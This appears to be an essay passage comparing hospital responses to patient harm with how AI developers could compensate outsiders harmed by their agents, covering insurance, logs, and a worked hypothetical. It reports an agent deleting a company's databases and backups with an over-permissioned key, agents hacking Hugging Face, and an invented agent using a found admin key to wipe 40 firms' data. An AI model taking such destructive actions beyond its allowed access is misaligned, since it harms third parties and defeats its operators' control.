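Patients often go back to the hospital that injured them. Aviva did, and according to Schulz, she and her mother found it traumatic to see familiar faces on the other side of their lawsuit. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* cites evidence that a good response may regain patients' trust and make them more willing to return. The hospital and the patient therefore both have reason to repair their relationship, but an outsider harmed by an AI agent usually has no relationship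 with its developer. An apology from the developer would probably prevent fewer claims than one from a hospital.

People harmed by an AI agent have one legal advantage if they have not signed a contract with the AI company, because the contract's cap on liability does not apply to them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that AI companies' contracts cap what the companies owe, which leaves their customers with the remaining risk.

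Outsiders also vary more than patients do, from individuals and small firms to companies like Hugging Face and governments. Money can replace most of what a firm loses when an agent deletes its invoices, so a fair offer is easier to calculate than one for a brain injury. But many legal systems are less generous to strangers who have lost only money than to people with physical injuries, so a developer may face less legal pressure to make an offer. It may also be tempted to look after the most powerful victims first. Australia's parliament, unlike a small firm, could question OpenAI's executives in public.

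### One flaw, many victims

Most hospital errors injure one patient at a time, whereas an AI model can fail in the same way in many places at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies supply over 80% of the AI models that businesses build on.

The closest hospital parallel is a mistake that exposes many patients to the same risk, such as improperly cleaning endoscopy instruments. In *Evaluating the implementation of a national disclosure policy for large-scale adverse events*, Maguire, Bokhour and colleagues (2016) studied nine such events at American veterans' hospitals, each affecting 168 to 6,805 patients. They interviewed 97 people, including patients, staff and leaders.

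The hospitals mostly sent certified letters, but most of the patients interviewed would have preferred a phone call first. One facility director said the letters took weeks to get approved, which made the hospital look as if it was hiding something. Many patients saw the story in the news before their letter arrived. Some hospitals had to send several rounds of letters because they missed people the first time. Even so, some patients said the disclosure had increased their trust.

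These findings are useful to a developer that has to contact many victims quickly. They provide little evidence about compensation, because the study did not count claims or payments. When a single flaw harms many people, all their claims arrive together, which makes compensation harder to afford. Learning from the harm is easier, because one review can explain what happened in every case.

### Who finds the harm, and what the logs record

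Patients usually know that they feel ill, even if they don't know why. But a firm may never notice that an agent has copied its files, and a firm that finds its files missing may not know whose agent deleted them. A developer is therefore more likely than a hospital to get away with saying nothing. Disclosure is also more likely to increase the number of claims than it is for a hospital, because few of the victims would have claimed otherwise. A developer that tells every victim may therefore fare worse than the hospitals did.

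A developer's main advantage over a hospital is its logs. A hospital investigator often depends on what a nurse remembers and is willing to admit. A developer can read the commands its agent ran, so its investigation suffers less if staff stay silent. It can also search its logs for harm that nobody reported, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face attack. Hospitals can do something similar only by paying people to read patients' charts.

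The logs won't show everything about an incident. Trout and colleagues warn that an agent can seem to be working normally while it produces plausible but wrong results. The agent may also have acted on a web page that has since changed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep system documentation and information about the agent's tools as well as its activity logs. These records may not explain why a manager accepted a risk, so reviewers still need staff to speak freely.

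### No settled standard of care

A hospital with a communication-and-resolution program pays when its care was substandard, and experienced doctors can usually say what a competent colleague would have done. Few people could say what running an AI agent competently requires, and Eastland found few court precedents to guide them.

Trout and colleagues compare four sets of rules that could help to define reasonable care:

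- *ISO 42001*, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out broad management principles.
- *The AI Risk Management Framework*, from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary and suggests technical safeguards.
- *STAR for AI*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, concentrates on cybersecurity.
- *AIUC-1*, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires AI systems to pass technical tests and changes every quarter.

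AI standards can differ widely on the same problem. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), NIST recommends some, and ISO 42001 does not mention them. Three of the paper's authors, including the lead author, disclose that they work for the company behind AIUC-1.

Following a standard would not guarantee that a developer won in court. Trout and colleagues expect American judges to keep weighing the cost of a precaution against its benefit, using what lawyers call the Hand formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

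*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost $50,000 a year to have a person approve every deletion an agent makes, which would remove a 2% annual chance of a bad one. If a bad deletion would cost outsiders $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000 and the developer can reasonably do without the approvals. If it would cost them $1 billion, the expected loss is $20 million and the developer clearly needs them. The formula is simple, but nobody has good estimates of *P* or *L* for a new agent.

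This uncertainty makes the hospitals' payment test hard to copy. A hospital that declines to pay can ask an outside doctor to confirm that its care was acceptable, but a developer would be judging itself by a standard it had partly chosen. A developer would do better to borrow from the no-fault schemes and pay whenever its agent acted on an outsider's system without permission and caused a loss, even though it would sometimes pay when a court would not have required it to.

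### Who would insure the payments

Michigan's hospitals could make early offers partly because the university owned their insurer. A large AI developer can likewise pay from its own funds, but a small one needs an insurer that will agree to early offers.

Many existing business policies neither mention nor exclude AI agents, because insurers wrote them without agents in mind. Insurers are now removing this accidental cover. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. The exclusions are spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to others, and policies for professional mistakes. In November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warned insurance brokers that most of their clients had not checked whether their policies covered AI.

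Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying their cover or extending it to AI. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that a cyber policy usually pays only after a security event such as a break-in, and an agent misusing access it was given may not count. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, describes a coding agent that deleted the databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used a valid key with too many permissions, so there was no intruder and perhaps no insured event. An outsider whose system is harmed by somebody else's agent is in a better position, because that agent is an intruder there. If the outsider has its own cyber policy, the insurer may pay and then pursue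 the developer.

Insurance cover for AI claims is often small. Salangsang warns that a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for a claim involving AI. Trout and colleagues report that specialist AI policies go up to $50 million, and CSIS puts OpenAI's cover at roughly $300 million. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and places some threats beyond conventional private insurance.

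A developer that apologises the day after an incident could also lose its insurance cover, because liability policies commonly forbid the policyholder to admit fault or promise money without the insurer's consent. The developer therefore needs to agree on a procedure for apologising with its insurer in advance. That may be difficult while insurers have so little experience of agents. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear.

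Insurers could support learning from incidents, but Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some have helped policyholders hide damaging information. They recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured report on an incident's causes before settling a major claim.

### An invented case with 40 victims

Suppose a developer tells one of its agents to free up space in the developer's account with a data-hosting company. The agent finds an administrator key that the host issued with too many permissions, and uses it to delete the records and backups of 40 other customers. These customers are small firms, such as builders, dentists and a bakery, that have never dealt with the developer. The table shows how the developer might respond, using illustrative dates and sums.

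| Step | Who acts | What each firm receives | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, first hour | The on-call engineer stops the agent and asks the host to cancel the key | No contact yet | The engineer's name |
| Preserving logs, first day | A records officer from outside the engineering team | A promise that the developer will keep the records of its case | Other firms' data |
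| Notification, first two days | Trained callers, using the host's contact list | A phone call, then a letter; help with recovering files; $2,000 towards its losses | Other firms' names |
| Blameless review, first three weeks | Engineers, led by a trained facilitator | A chance to describe the damage and ask questions | What staff tell the reviewers, and the reviewers' opinions |
| Claims investigation, weeks two to five | An independent accountant | An assessment of its loss, and $1,500 for its own adviser | The firm's financial records |
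| Apology, week five | A senior executive | A full apology and a plain account of the facts | No part of the apology |
| Offer, week six | The claims team | A written offer, with 60 days to decide | The amount, if both sides agree |
| Check on changes, after 3 and 12 months | An outside tester | The results in plain language | Details that would help an attacker |

An alert shows deletions in accounts that do not belong to the developer. The engineer on call stops the agent without waiting for permission, and reports that she saw a similar alert the day before and ignored it. Edmondson's study of hospital units suggests that she is more likely to admit this if she trusts her manager.

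The records officer copies the agent's instructions and commands, the alerts, and the staff's messages to storage where the engineers cannot alter them. She also asks the host to keep its own logs. Each firm can see the records of its own case, just as American patients can obtain a hospital's original records.

The experience of the veterans' hospitals supports notifying the firm by phone first and in writing afterwards, with a script prepared before any incident and one named executive who can approve it within hours. The caller explains that the developer's agent deleted the firm's files, apologizes, and says what the company does not yet know. Speed matters even more than it does for most patients, because specialists can sometimes recover deleted files if nobody has written over them. The firm does not have to sign anything to receive the $2,000.

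*Blameless review.* The reviewers ask why the agent was able to use the key, why nothing limited what it could delete, and why ignoring the first alert had seemed reasonable. Denmark keeps safety reports separate from complaints and compensation, which supports keeping the reviewers' discussions away from the claims team. The Illinois hospital shows that staff can report more while their employer admits errors and pays for them. The reviewers also hear from the firms, because the Norwegian patients had wanted such an exchange and did not get one.

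The accountant who investigates a firm's claim sees the logs and the firm's books, but not the review. She asks only whether the agent deleted the files without permission and what that cost the firm. New Zealand's experience with its old "medical error" test supports not asking about fault. The host may also be partly responsible because it issued the key, but the developer can ask it for a contribution later, without making the firms wait.

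*Apology.* The caller has already apologised for the deletion, so the executive can also accept responsibility for its causes. The executive should give the facts and a date for the offer along with the apology, because McMichael's work suggests that apologies made outside a wider program can make claims more expensive. Maguire and colleagues quote an employee who thought the hospital's director should have been in the testing clinic, apologising to veterans in person. An executive could reasonably visit or phone all 40 firms.

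*Offers.* The accountant sorts the losses into three groups.

| What happened to the firm | Firms | Average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored its files from its own copies | 25 | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| Had to rebuild several weeks of records | 12 | $25,000 | $300,000 |
| Lost nearly everything | 3 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| All firms | 40 | $21,250 | $850,000 |

The firms' advisers cost up to $60,000. File recovery, the accountant and the outside tester cost another $190,000, bringing the whole response to $1.1 million. Every firm gets an offer whether or not it asks for one, because many of the people in Moore's study had wanted their hospitals to be more proactive. Firms also get independent advice, and can ask for more compensation if they discover a further loss within a year, because Kraman worried about grateful, poorly informed patients.

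*Check on changes.* The developer promises that its agents will no longer be able to delete anything outside the developer's own accounts. The tester gives an agent a similar key to see whether the block works, and the developer sends the result to all 40 firms. Most patients in Moore's study did not get this kind of follow-up from their hospitals.

This program might not save the developer money. If each lawsuit would cost $250,000 in legal fees and damages, the response costs as much as four or five lawsuits. Fewer than four firms might sue if the developer kept quiet, especially if the firms never learned whose agent was responsible. Claims fell at Michigan and Erlanger, but that does not show that openness would be cheaper here. The stronger argument for the program is that the developer's agent caused these losses and the firms should not have to bear them.

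### If the flaw hit 40,000 firms

With the same mix of losses, 40,000 firms would lose $850 million. The first payments of $2,000 each would cost $80 million alone, more than the largest specialist AI policies would cover. If the developer had $300 million of usable insurance and nothing else, it could pay about 35% of each loss, so a firm that lost $150,000 would get about $53,000. A rich developer might pay the rest from its own funds, as CSIS says Anthropic is doing with a $1.5 billion settlement, but a small one would probably go bankrupt.

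The insurer's payment could depend on whether the policy counts the deletions as one event or several. Trout and colleagues point out that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the World Trade Center's two towers were one event or two. The developer's policy might, for example, cover losses above $100,000 per event, up to $10 million per event.

| | Insurer pays if all the deletions are one event | Insurer pays if each firm's loss is a separate event |
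|---|---|---|
| 40 firms | $750,000 | $150,000 |
| 40,000 firms | $10 million | $150 million, unless the policy has a lower overall limit |

The developer would want the deletions to count as one event if they affected 40 firms, because only the three largest losses exceed $100,000 on their own, but as separate events if they affected 40,000. It needs to settle the wording before it has an incident, and its insurer may well refuse to take on the larger risk. Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims arising from the same AI provider's error.

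The personal parts of the response would also have to change. Half an hour on the phone with each firm would take 20,000 hours, or five weeks for 100 full-time callers. They could reach the 3,000 worst-hit firms in two days, while the others received an email and a helpline number. The accountant could not examine every firm's books, so the developer could offer a flat $4,000 to any firm that had restored its files and check a random sample for false claims. That would leave about 15,000 firms for individual assessment. Standard payments would be quicker, but less accurate for unusual firms.

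The blameless review would hardly change, because the same flaw would have caused all the losses. The factual account would have to be public, and the developer should publish it before journalists do. An independent administrator should control the money so that firms that complain early do not use it up.

Hospital evidence offers little guidance at this scale. The largest of the nine veterans' events was a disclosure exercise involving 6,805 patients, and it did not test compensation. Trout and colleagues suggest that leading developers insure one another through a jointly owned mutual, as nuclear power companies do. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. Either could keep the offers affordable, but a developer would also need a reason to prevent the next failure, such as higher premiums after an incident or having to pay a large share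 of the loss itself.

### If a manager was reckless

If the logs in the case of the 40 firms showed that a manager understood a warning about the agent's access to the key but told staff to mute the alerts until after a product demonstration, the manager's conduct would count as reckless under a just-culture test.

The offers to the firms should stay the same, because their losses are the same. But the company needs a separate disciplinary investigation, run by people who did not take part in the review. These investigators can use the warning, the manager's message and their own interviews, but not what staff told the reviewers. Denmark's law makes a similar distinction. The firms should learn that a manager overrode a warning and that the company has dealt with it, but they don't need the manager's name. The insurer may object to paying, because policies often exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

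*Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* argues that hospital investigations of this kind are more likely than traditional ones to expose problems with professional conduct, and that leaders must be ready to deal with them. Maguire and colleagues' interviewees supported discipline and job loss where a staff member had knowingly used unsafe practices. But when one hospital's director lost his job, an employee said people throughout the hospital felt they "could be out at any time". The developer should therefore explain to its staff why the manager's conduct differed from an honest mistake.

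One sign of failure would be a factual account with the phrase "alerts were inactive" but no mention of who muted them. Another would be punishing the engineer who muted them but not the manager who ordered it. If the company had misused the review itself, staff might stop reporting incidents, which an outsider could detect by comparing the incidents in a sample of logs with those staff had reported.

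### If a firm rejects the offer and sues

One of the three worst-hit firms turns down $150,000. It says that the deletion also cost it a large contract, and sues for $600,000. It thinks it has an even chance of winning, and its lawyer would keep a third. On average it could expect to receive

0.5 × (2/3) × $600,000 = $200,000.

Suing is reasonable, even if nobody at the developer acted in bad faith. If the developer agrees about the odds and expects to spend $150,000 on its defence, it can expect the case to cost $450,000. Any settlement between $200,000 and $450,000 would leave both sides better off on average than a trial. The developer should offer to let a neutral expert value the lost contract.

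The firm should continue to receive the factual account, the records of its own case and the results of the safety tests. Otherwise it could have an experience like Aviva's. Schulz reports that mediation produced no offer and that the litigation took place more than two years after Aviva's injury. Aviva had hoped the hospital would learn from its mistakes, but "that didn't come up in the lawsuit".

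The weakest part of the design is that a court hearing the lawsuit might order the developer to hand over its blameless review, as one did with Capital One's report. If the developer puts the facts in one document and the reviewers' opinions in another, and gives the firm the facts before the firm asks a court for them, a judge may see less need to order disclosure of the opinions.

If the developer's lawyers took over, the suing firm would receive less information than the 39 that settled. After the next incident, the engineers might hold a meeting but write nothing down. A large award would not by itself prove that the other offers were unfair, because the other firms may not have lost a contract. But if the court valued the same kinds of loss much more highly than the accountant had, the developer should reopen the other settlements. Reopening them would be affordable for 40 firms, but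 for 40,000 it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which would give the developer a strong reason to fight the first lawsuit as hard as it could.

### If reviewers find earlier incidents

The reviewers find in the logs that the agent deleted files at six other firms two months earlier. An engineer noticed and restored what he could, but nobody told the firms.

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack also revealed earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR and Redwood could not easily have found them, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The invented developer's reviewers therefore need permission to trace the flaw back to the day the agent first had access to the key.

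Within two days, they should tell the claims team when the earlier deletions happened and whose files they affected. These are facts about the incident, so the review's confidentiality does not cover them. The reasons the engineer gave the reviewers stay private. The claims team then starts again with the six firms. At the same average loss, compensating them would cost $127,500.

Health Imaging's *NEJM*, a summary of a 2010 New England Journal of Medicine paper, recommends disclosing large-scale hospital errors even to patients who suffered no physical harm, which supports telling all six. A firm whose files the engineer fully restored may still want to know that an agent had been in its system.

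The original 40 firms also need to know about the earlier deletions, because these are evidence that the developer could have prevented the later ones. Any firm that has already settled should be allowed to reconsider, since it signed without knowing about them. If the engineer thought that restoring the files had solved the problem, the developer should treat his silence as an honest mistake and make escalation easier. If he hid the deletions to protect a deadline, it should investigate him separately. A short amnesty, similar to the ten days that American pilots get, might encourage staff to reveal other unreported incidents.

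The clearest sign of failure would be a victim learning of an earlier incident from a journalist or a court document. An independent auditor could find out sooner by reading a random sample of the agent's past runs. A sample of 300 runs has about a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 1% of runs. But even if the auditor finds no undisclosed harm in that sample, a developer with 100,000 runs could still have hundreds of undisclosed incidents. The auditor should therefore also search for runs in which an agent used somebody else's credentials or deleted files outside the developer's accounts.
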